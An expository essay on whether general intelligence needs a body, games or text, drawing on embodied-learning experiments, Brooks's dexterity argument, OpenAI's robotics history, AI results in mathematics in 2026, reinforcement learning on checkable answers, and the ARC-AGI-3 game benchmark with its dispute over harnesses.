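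The parasitic wasp that Burden and colleagues mention, *Megaphragma mymaripenne*, flies and finds hosts with very few neurons, which shows how little control some bodies need. The entomologist Alexey Polilov reported in 2012 that this wasp, about a fifth of a millimetre long, has around 7,400 neurons. About 95% of them lose their nuclei before the adult emerges, but they apparently go on carrying signals for the few days that it lives. The figure of fewer than 400 that Burden and colleagues give counts only the neurons that keep their nuclei.

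Even 7,400 neurons is far fewer than a honeybee's million or so. The wasp's small size makes control easier because it can fall without injury, and its oar-like wings suit air that is effectively thick at that scale. It also has very few kinds of things to do. The wasp is good evidence that perception and movement don't always require a large brain, but such a specialist is almost the opposite of a general intelligence.

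People also use movement to help them think. Robohub's *Why intelligence requires both body and brain* describes a finding that experienced Tetris players rotate the falling pieces on the screen to work out where they fit, and that this is quicker than rotating them mentally. The pieces exist only in a game, so the players benefit from being able to act rather than from handling a physical object.

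### Simulated bodies with real constraints

If limits on a body improve learning, researchers should be able to impose some and measure the effect. In 2021 Agrim Gupta and colleagues at Stanford University did this with simulated creatures, in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*. Each creature had a round head and jointed limbs with limited strength and range of movement. The researchers started with 576 random bodies and gave each one a neural network, which learned to control it over 5 million steps of reinforcement learning. They then compared creatures in groups of four and copied the body of the best in each group, with a random change such as an extra limb or a heavier one. The offspring inherited only the body, and its network learned from scratch.

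Each run tried about 4,000 bodies. Some populations evolved on flat ground, some on hills and rubble, and some on rough ground where they also had to push a box to a target. Gupta and colleagues then took the best bodies from each setting, gave them untrained networks and tested them on eight new tasks. On most of these tasks, bodies that had evolved pushing a box over rough ground did better than bodies that had evolved on flat ground.

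The bodies also became easier to control. Within ten generations, the best creatures needed about half as long to reach a set level of performance, although the researchers had selected only for the final score. They attribute the faster learning to more stable and energy-efficient bodies. If they are right, the result is an evolved version of what McGeer achieved by design. The experiment shows that a good body makes physical skills easier to learn, but the new tasks all involved moving around or pushing things, so it did not test whether a good body also helps with language or mathematics.

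Brains face physical limits too, since long nerve fibres take up space and energy. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues reported an experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that charged artificial neural networks for their wiring. They gave each of a network's 100 units a position in an imaginary box, five units long, five wide and four high. During training, the network had to reduce

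$$\text{task error} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $c_{ij}$ measures how easily signals pass between them by all the routes in the network. The factor $\gamma$ sets how heavily wiring is penalised relative to mistakes. If neighbouring units are one unit of distance apart, opposite corners of the box are about 6.4 apart, so a connection between those corners adds about 6.4 times as much to the penalty as a connection between neighbours with the same strength and the same $c_{ij}$.

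In a small navigation puzzle, a network was shown a goal's location, waited, and then chose which of two moves led towards it. Achterberg and colleagues trained a thousand networks with the wiring penalty and another thousand that were penalised only for the strength of their connections. The networks with the wiring penalty developed several features of real brains together. Their units formed tightly connected groups with a few links between them, units with similar functions tended to lie close together, and the networks used less activity to solve the puzzle.

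These networks were more like brains, but they were no better at the puzzle than the others. The experiment used networks of only 100 units and one easy task, so it can't show whether penalising wiring would make a large network more intelligent. It does show that a single penalty can produce several kinds of organisation that nobody programmed separately.

Both experiments support the idea that constraints are useful, but they weaken the case for physical bodies, because the constraints existed only in software. Simulation also made the experiment with creatures practical. Twenty billion practice steps, at twenty steps a second, would take one physical robot about 32 years, and its builders would have to make a new body every three days. Simulators leave out some constraints, which is a reason to check results on real machines, but it doesn't show that learning has to happen on them.

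### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Brooks now bases much of his case on hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticised companies such as Tesla and Figure for planning to train humanoids on video of people doing everyday tasks. The companies hoped to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, in which networks learned from huge datasets with little hand-coded knowledge.

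Brooks replied that in all three fields, engineers had first put the data into a form that preserved what people need. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods that came partly from telephone engineering, which aimed to make words clear to a distant listener. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and detect the same patterns anywhere in the picture, as cells in the visual areas of animal brains do. Language models start from writing, which people invented to communicate across distance and time. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, store it and play it back to someone else.

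A video therefore leaves out much of what a hand does. Brooks cites an estimate that the hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes two films from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish touch researcher. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles as she turns it, and takes about four times as long.

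But she did light the match, and she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. She had also just lost a sense she had relied on all her life, while a robot could learn the task without it from the beginning. One of Brooks's readers made this point and suggested that robots could use other sensors, such as ultrasound. Brooks replied that he did not object to such solutions and was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras.

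He also thinks companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. A policy reacts to the latest observation, whereas a person seems to follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it. He praised a device from MIT that collects richer data. A person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 cm away and controls it by moving their fingers. The robot hand records what it touches, while the wearer feels some of the forces on its joints.

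Brooks predicted that profitable humanoids with "even minimal dexterity" were more than ten years away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a few years away, according to Scientific American. The magazine also reported that most humanoids were still learning from human operators or in simulators. Nobody can check Brooks's prediction before 2035, and profits will depend on prices as well as dexterity.

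Some later results count against a broad reading of his argument. The *HomeBody* robot tidied an unfamiliar kitchen. In December 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its robot arms had turned a sock inside out, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. The tasks came from a list of challenges by Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson, which Brooks had recommended in his essay as a test of dexterity. The arms had simple grippers and cameras but no sense of touch.

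His narrower claim about video has held up better. People steered Physical Intelligence's arms by remote control to teach them the tasks, so the training data recorded what the robots themselves did. The *HomeBody* robot had ready-made gripping skills. Neither result shows a robot learning to use its hands mainly by watching people. A robot can also squeeze a sock too hard without damaging it, whereas a match would snap.

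### Models that have no body

Language models seriously challenge the claim that intelligence needs a body, because they can discuss, explain and solve problems in a very wide range of subjects without having one. In 1990 Brooks dismissed typed input and output as of no further interest because they lacked physical grounding. In 2025 he acknowledged that language models had succeeded without the experience of the world that everyone had expected them to need, and said that this had astonished him too.

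Defenders of the body view reply that language models learn from text that records the experience of people who do have bodies. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) gives the example of asking whether a banana is ripe enough to eat. Any explanation eventually depends on other people having eaten bananas of that colour without harm, so a language model can answer correctly only because those people ate them.

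This reply is correct about where the knowledge came from, but it weakens much of the original claim. If a machine can inherit what people have learned through their bodies, it doesn't need its own body to know it, just as most people learn from others that a mushroom is poisonous.

Text is less useful for learning skills that people can't describe, such as judging how hard to grip a wet glass. A model trained only on text should therefore do worst when it has to control a body. In an experiment by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, models did worse with a simulated robot than in writing, which fits this prediction. But a model can fill such gaps with recordings from robots, without first having to acquire all its other knowledge through a body.

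Tan and Jaiswal also argue from what people mean by general intelligence. They expect most researchers to doubt that a machine has it until the machine has successfully operated a robot in uncontrolled, everyday conditions for a long time. They consider the objection that general intelligence might cover only learning, planning and reasoning, with movement left to robotics. They reply that the same reasoning would also allow vision and language to be removed from the definition, until only abstract planning was left.

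Human examples make it hard to include much dexterity in the definition of general intelligence. One of Brooks's readers mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work or nursing requires. That is a fair defence of his argument about robots, but nobody would say that she lacks general intelligence. Her case shows that general intelligence doesn't require skilled hands, though not that a mind can develop without a body, since she has one.

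Other supporters of embodiment put more weight on acting than on having limbs. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites a 1963 experiment with pairs of kittens on a carousel. One kitten turned the carousel by walking while the other rode, so both received the same visual input. Both had bodies, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw, and only that kitten developed normally.

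Paolo and his co-authors count anything as embodied if it perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from the results, and they include a router that learns to manage network traffic. Tan and Jaiswal's definition also allows virtual environments. By these definitions, AlphaStar was embodied while it trained, so the claim that intelligence needs a body does not favour robots over games. The claim still counts against systems that learn only from a fixed collection of text, but language models trained by reinforcement learning have also learned from the results of their own actions.

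## The view that text is enough to begin with

Supporters of the text view would first train a machine on what people have written. They point out that the AI systems with the widest range of abilities so far learned mainly by predicting human text, and later images as well, and that neither robots nor games were central to their training.

### What a network learns by predicting text

A language model is a neural network that receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or part of a word, that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the network does this for trillions of words of human writing. Training adjusts the network to reduce

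$$-\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. Take the sentence "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it broke." If the network gives "broke" a probability of 0.1, its penalty is 2.3. If it gives 0.6, the penalty is 0.5. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right answer.

A language model can't get its prediction error very low with grammar alone. It helps to know that glass is brittle and stone is hard when predicting the end of a sentence about glass hitting stone, and to be able to add when predicting the last line of a worked sum. Models that handle pictures convert small patches of an image into the same kind of numbers they use for words, and learn from images together with the surrounding text.

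Pretraining also covers many subjects at once, since a large collection of text includes law, cooking and chemistry, and one network learns from all of it. By contrast, DeepMind had to train a separate copy of AlphaZero for each board game, and a roboticist has to set up each task in a room or a simulator.

### OpenAI's path from games to text

OpenAI's history is a useful case because it worked on games, robots and text within a few years of each other. In December 2016, a year after its founding, it released Universe, a platform that turned more than a thousand games, websites and other programs into training environments. An agent received the pixels on the screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped to develop a single agent that could use its experience of some programs to master unfamiliar ones quickly. But the programs ran in real time, so training lost much of the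 speed that makes simulators attractive, and Universe never produced such an agent.

OpenAI had more success with a single game. Its Dota 2 system beat the world champions in April 2019, and that October its robotics team showed a robot hand, trained in simulation, solving a Rubik's Cube. Another group at the company had meanwhile been training networks to predict text. The first, GPT, appeared in 2018, and GPT-3 followed in 2020. Given a few examples in its input, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task.

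OpenAI wound down its robotics team in 2020, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). The public learned of it in July 2021, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who had worked on the robot hand, mentioned it on a podcast. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, his main reason was that a lack of data was holding robotics back, while other fields were "very, very rich with data."

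Zaremba said the team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and self-generated data. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reports that he still believed in that approach for robotics but had concluded that it lacked some components of general intelligence. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that pretraining gives a model "100x cheaper IQ points". The figure is a guess, but it explains the decision to abandon robotics. Zaremba had concluded that text would lead to general intelligence for much less money, though he had not ruled out getting there with robots.

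ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and made language models OpenAI's main business. This history supports Zaremba's judgement about cost, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because OpenAI went on to spend far more computing power on text than it had spent on robots or games. Nobody knows what the robotics and games teams would have done with the same budget.

### Mathematics and software in 2026

Mathematics now provides some of the best evidence for the text view. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) recalls that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026, when the previous record for a full year was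 four. They had resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025.

Of the top 300 problems, 95 were resolved during 2026, 88 by AI systems or people working with them and seven by people working without AI. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and djbinder calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

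Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. These figures don't support the possible objection that computers are good at finding counterexamples, since a single example that breaks a rule can settle a question without much theory.

The results also extend beyond a few hand-picked problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100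 to $1,000.

Software provides a second kind of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It then works out the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

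### What this evidence leaves out

A computer can check proofs and programs, but not most other work. METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

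Office work shows a similar gap. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities, some of the tasks its employees do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but they were real work rather than exam questions.

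Language models do better under Legg and Hutter's definition of general intelligence than under Chollet's. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards success in many environments, and a language model can do something useful in almost any environment that accepts typed input. Chollet's measure divides by experience, which heavily penalizes language models because they need so much text. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models, which appear in several experiments below, on about 36 trillion words and parts of words. A 13-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, a few hundred thousand times fewer.

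Evidence from mathematics and software doesn't measure physical skill. It covers a large part of what people mean by reasoning and knowledge, but much less of what people do when the goal is vague, the result takes months to appear, or the work needs hands.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Supporters of the games view can reasonably reply that the models behind these results were trained to do more than predict text. After pretraining, developers improve them by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which looks a lot like playing for a score.

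Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The model writes 16 separate answers, each with its reasoning. The answers differ because the model picks each word at random, using probabilities it has calculated. In some answers, it subtracts the 50 multiples of 2 and the 20 multiples of 5 from 100 and gets 30. In others, it also adds back the ten multiples of 10, which it had subtracted twice, and gets the correct answer, 40.

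A program then compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A common method, called GRPO, converts the rewards into a score for each answer relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes the words in answers with positive scores more likely and the words in the others less likely. The updated model then answers a new set of problems.

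If only one answer in 16 is right, it scores 3.87, so a rare success changes the model the most. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always, much as self-play gives a program an opponent of its own strength. The checking program checks only the final answer, so a model that reaches 40 by luck gets the same reward as one that reaches it by sound reasoning.

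*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives typical figures for a small experiment. Training lasted 200 steps, and each step used 16 answers to each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million answers. For programming, the checker runs the code on test cases. For formal proofs, software such as Lean verifies every line.

Training a model on problems that a program can mark closely resembles training it on a game. There is a clear score, and the model can start again at once and make thousands of attempts in parallel. This supports the claim that games are a source of methods, since researchers developed much of reinforcement learning on them. Such training would also help explain why models have improved most on problems of this kind. If pretraining alone explained the recent gains, models might be expected to judge philosophical arguments about as well as they write proofs, because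 human writing contains a great deal of philosophy.

But the method depends on pretraining. DQN could start Breakout with random moves because a randomly moving paddle sometimes hits the ball. A language model with random weights, choosing from a vocabulary of about 150,000 word parts, would produce the right three-word-part answer about once in 3.4 quadrillion attempts. Virtually every group of 16 answers would score zero, so training would never get started. Pretraining makes some of the first attempts succeed. People also still write many of the problems.

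### Does playing games improve reasoning elsewhere?

Games might also supply the training data for these models. Several experiments test this by taking a language model, training it only on games, and then giving it problems in mathematics and other subjects.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three text games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. One model played both sides and received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training lasted 400 steps, each with 128 samples of play, and included no mathematics problems.

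Self-play caused a problem because one side of a game often has an advantage. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting from each reward the running average result for that side of that game. If the first player at noughts and crosses has been averaging 0.5, a win counts as 0.5 and a loss as −1.5. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only its moves, and its scores on other tests fell.

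The table gives the average percentage on eight tests, six of them mainly mathematical. As a control, Liu and colleagues trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
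| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition with 30 questions, the smallest model went from about three correct answers to about six. Training on Kuhn poker alone produced most of its improvement, raising its average score to 43.4. In its written reasoning, the model worked through cases one by one about as often in mathematics as in games. It calculated expected values, which is essential in poker, much less often in mathematics.

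The results also depended on the opponent. Training against random moves made the model worse. Training against a fixed version of Google's Gemini helped a little, but the gains levelled off once the model had found weaknesses to exploit. This is good evidence that the model gained more from competing than the ability to follow a game's rules.

However, only base models made large gains, and these have been through pretraining but little or no training in answering questions. The two models in the table whose developers had already trained them beyond pretraining gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Games may therefore have taught the base models mainly to reason at length before answering, which many other kinds of training also teach. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained for the same 400 steps on mathematics, the obvious alternative, so it can't show whether games are better or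 worse.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried arcade-style games with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and had already learned to follow instructions. They call their method ViGaL. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10×10 board, and the model has to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it sees two views of an object and decides whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model gets 1 point for a correct answer and another 0.1 for using the required format.

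After training on both games, the model's average score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on three tests of mathematics with pictures, and from 44.8% to 57.1% on two tests of geometry. It improved most on arithmetic questions about scenes of coloured blocks, from 54.9% to 81.7%. It gained two points on college-level questions from many subjects.

Xie and colleagues ran several controls on Snake. When they replaced the correct moves with random ones, the model's overall average barely changed from its starting value. This control matters because earlier researchers found that some models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. When the model imitated correct moves instead of learning by reinforcement, its mathematics score fell by almost ten points.

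Another control weakens the claim about mathematics. GPT-4o wrote hints for the Snake instructions, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Training on Snake raised the mathematics average from 47.7% to 49.4% with these hints, but only to 48.0% without them. Most of that small gain therefore depended on advice about how to reason.

Xie and colleagues also compare ViGaL with MM-Eureka, a version of the same model trained on mathematics. ViGaL leads by half a point in mathematics and by nearly 29 points in geometry. The geometry lead comes entirely from one of two tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8%. On the other, MM-Eureka scored 53.1%, slightly better than ViGaL. A score as low as 3.8% from a model trained on mathematics suggests a problem with the format of its answers, so the geometry lead isn't good evidence that training on games works better than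 training on mathematics.

Later work has also found transfer from puzzles. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on logic puzzles after pretraining, first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. The model improved on hard mathematics tests, and the experiment separated the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the worked solutions. With an extra reward for unusual reasoning, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by another seven percentage points.

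A fairer comparison would train copies of one model on games, mathematics and code, then test them all on the same unfamiliar problems. *GlyphBench* (2026) uses this design with Qwen3.5-4B. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, researchers are still actively debating the wider question of how far reinforcement learning helps outside the subject it trains on.

These experiments give some support to the claim that games are a source of training data, since a few simple games can improve a small model's reasoning in other subjects. The improvement is largest in models with little other training. All the models tested are tiny compared with the ones that prove theorems, and all had been trained on a large amount of human text before they played any games.

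### Robot builders start from the same models

Supporters of the body view reply that a model that can't act in the physical world isn't general, even if it can prove many theorems. OpenAI seems to accept some of this. Its job advertisement *Prototyping Lab Technician, Robotics* describes the robotics team as pushing towards "AGI-level intelligence in dynamic, real-world settings".

OpenAI rebuilt a robotics team in 2024 and announced a partnership with the humanoid maker Figure. The partnership ended in February 2025, when Figure decided to develop its own AI. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened a laboratory that month. By January 2026, about 100 people there were collecting data to train a robotic arm in household tasks. Ticong's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (2026) reports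 that in May Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, advertised robotics jobs in hardware, operations and machine learning.

In November 2026 OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team again. In 2020 it had done so because robots produced too little data to be worth pursuing. This time, Shao reports, the company had found that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. At the start of the year its researchers had instead expected to build on Sora, a model that generates video. OpenAI moved the robotics researchers into its main research group and the hardware staff into its products division. It says it is still developing a humanoid, which Altman hopes to show in public in 2027.

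Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI apparently sees robotics as "no longer a special problem" but one more use for a general model, like legal or financial work. Money may also have played a part, since OpenAI was making heavy losses and Altman had told staff to give up "side quests".

Other robot builders have chosen the same starting point. *HomeBody* is one example, and many companies build vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, on top of networks trained on web text and pictures. This supports the view that text is enough to begin with.

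Robot builders still have to add what text lacks, which is why OpenAI needed those 100 people to collect data. Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* that Altman thinks a humanoid's "brain" is harder to make than its body. Brooks would expect the hands to be at least as hard as the brain.

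## Does skill at games carry over to unfamiliar games?

Researchers can test whether a program's skill at one game is general by giving it a game it has never played. Agents trained on a single game do badly on this test. In 2026, however, the best language models learned to solve unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most people need, as long as the game paused while they computed each move.

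### Skill that practice can buy

Chollet gives little credit for skill at a fixed game, because developers can produce it with enough practice. The more of a game an agent has practised, the less its victories show about how well it copes with new situations. For example, OpenAI Five's win over the Dota champions did not show how it would have played with heroes outside the 17 it had practised.

Small changes to a game can make a trained agent fail. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious tested an agent that had learned Breakout after moving the paddle a few pixels up the screen. The agent's score collapsed, although a person would barely notice the difference. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of a 2026 paper by the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues, also reports that a shift in colours or positions can make a trained agent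 useless.

In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well agents' skill carries over to new levels of a game. They used Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program generates as many levels as researchers want. They trained agents on a fixed number of levels and tested them on others. The agents generally needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they did well on new ones. With fewer, they mostly learned the levels they had seen.

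A new level in a Procgen game has the same rules, controls and goal as the training levels, while an unfamiliar game may change all three. DQN and AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, and none of these networks was tested on an unfamiliar game.

### A hundred games from the app stores

General-purpose models can at least attempt games they were not trained to play. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose measuring general intelligence by how well a machine learns any game that people might design and enjoy, given the same playing time as a person. They reason that people design games as small versions of real activities, so the full range of games requires most human skills.

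To build a first version of the test, the researchers collected about 7,500 popular titles from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, and used a language model to choose those that suited short sessions and had a clear score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each. A researcher then played it and sent it back for fixes until it worked. Each game took about half an hour to produce, and the researchers made 100.

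Each of the 106 human participants played ten of the games for two minutes apiece. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played all 100. None could respond fast enough to play live, so the software paused the game after each second of play. The model then looked at recent screenshots and its own notes, and chose its key presses for the next second. Many models needed at least 20 minutes to finish two minutes of play.

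The best model reached 8.5% of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean, which very low scores reduce sharply. The models scored less than 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games, and usually 10–30% on the others. If a model scored 20% on two-thirds of the games and 1%, the lowest score the calculation allows, on the rest, its geometric mean would be 7.4% and its ordinary average 13.7%. Models beat the median person on a handful of easy games.

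Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because the models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games that need little timing. They did worst at games that demanded memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

Applying known rules was probably not the main difficulty. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete rules of 35 games in a formal language and asked it for the exact position after the next move. It averaged 95.6% accuracy, though models became less accurate when they had to work out the result of several moves. The same model scored less than 10% of the human median in the experiment by Ying and colleagues, where it had to learn how each game behaved from pictures and remember what it learned.

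All seven models are now several generations old, so the 8.5% figure reflects the technology at the start of 2026. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test Chollet helped design, show what has happened since.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the test in March 2026. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the 135 small games that an in-house studio made by hand for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

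The games rely only on ideas that the designers consider basic to human thought, such as solid objects, symmetry, bouncing and the notion that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also required that random play win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, except in the easy opening levels.

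Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less.

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. There were 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. For each level, the designers ranked the people who completed it by how many actions they used, and took roughly the middle person's count as the human baseline. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline was the third-lowest count.

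A model's score on a level depends on how its number of actions, $a$, compares with the baseline, $h$:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is ten actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%. One that needs 100 would score 1%, but the software stops the model after five times the human number of actions. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the total.

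In a game with five levels, the level scores are multiplied by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their sum is divided by 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on level one, uses twice as many actions on levels two and three, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15%. The total score is the average over all games.

A score of 100% is much better than an ordinary player's result, because the baseline leaves out people who failed a level, whose own scores would include a zero for that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

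### From under 1% to 30%

At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the four leading models. A model that completed only the first level of every game, at the human baseline, would have scored 6.7%, so these models were failing even at levels meant as tutorials.

The next models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 recordings to explain why. Most often, a model noticed what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined them to reproduce the target pattern.

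The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, and in another it wavered between Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Knowledge of familiar games carried over, but it led the models to waste actions on rules that didn't apply.

A lucky win could be just as misleading. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but the model kept acting on that assumption and never recovered.

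Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no earlier model had solved, four of them at or above the human level. Opus 5 also wrote its own equations for how objects in a game reflected one another, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before.

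### The dispute over the harness

The official test ran every model in the same simple harness, the software that shows the model each picture, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In July OpenAI objected that this harness made its models forget their earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written, but not the reasoning behind them.

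The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 pictures. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of deleting its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

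ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of specially built harnesses. Before the launch, the foundation had hired researchers to build them using only three public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained a strategy that suited some games, so the people who wrote it deserve part of the credit for the improvement on TR87.

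OpenAI's settings differ in that they contain no strategy for any game. They let the model remember its own thoughts, as every human tester could. ARC Prize later added a second harness of this kind, called the Provider Adapter, and now reports results from both. In its standard harness, a model has to decide what to write down for later, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do.

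When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for promoting the higher figure. The 62.7% score is the fair one to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since both come from ARC Prize's own software, and it is still an eightfold improvement in two months.

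Astra's results suggest that memory was a bigger obstacle than reasoning. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% using no extra reasoning, compared with only 62.7% in the standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting.

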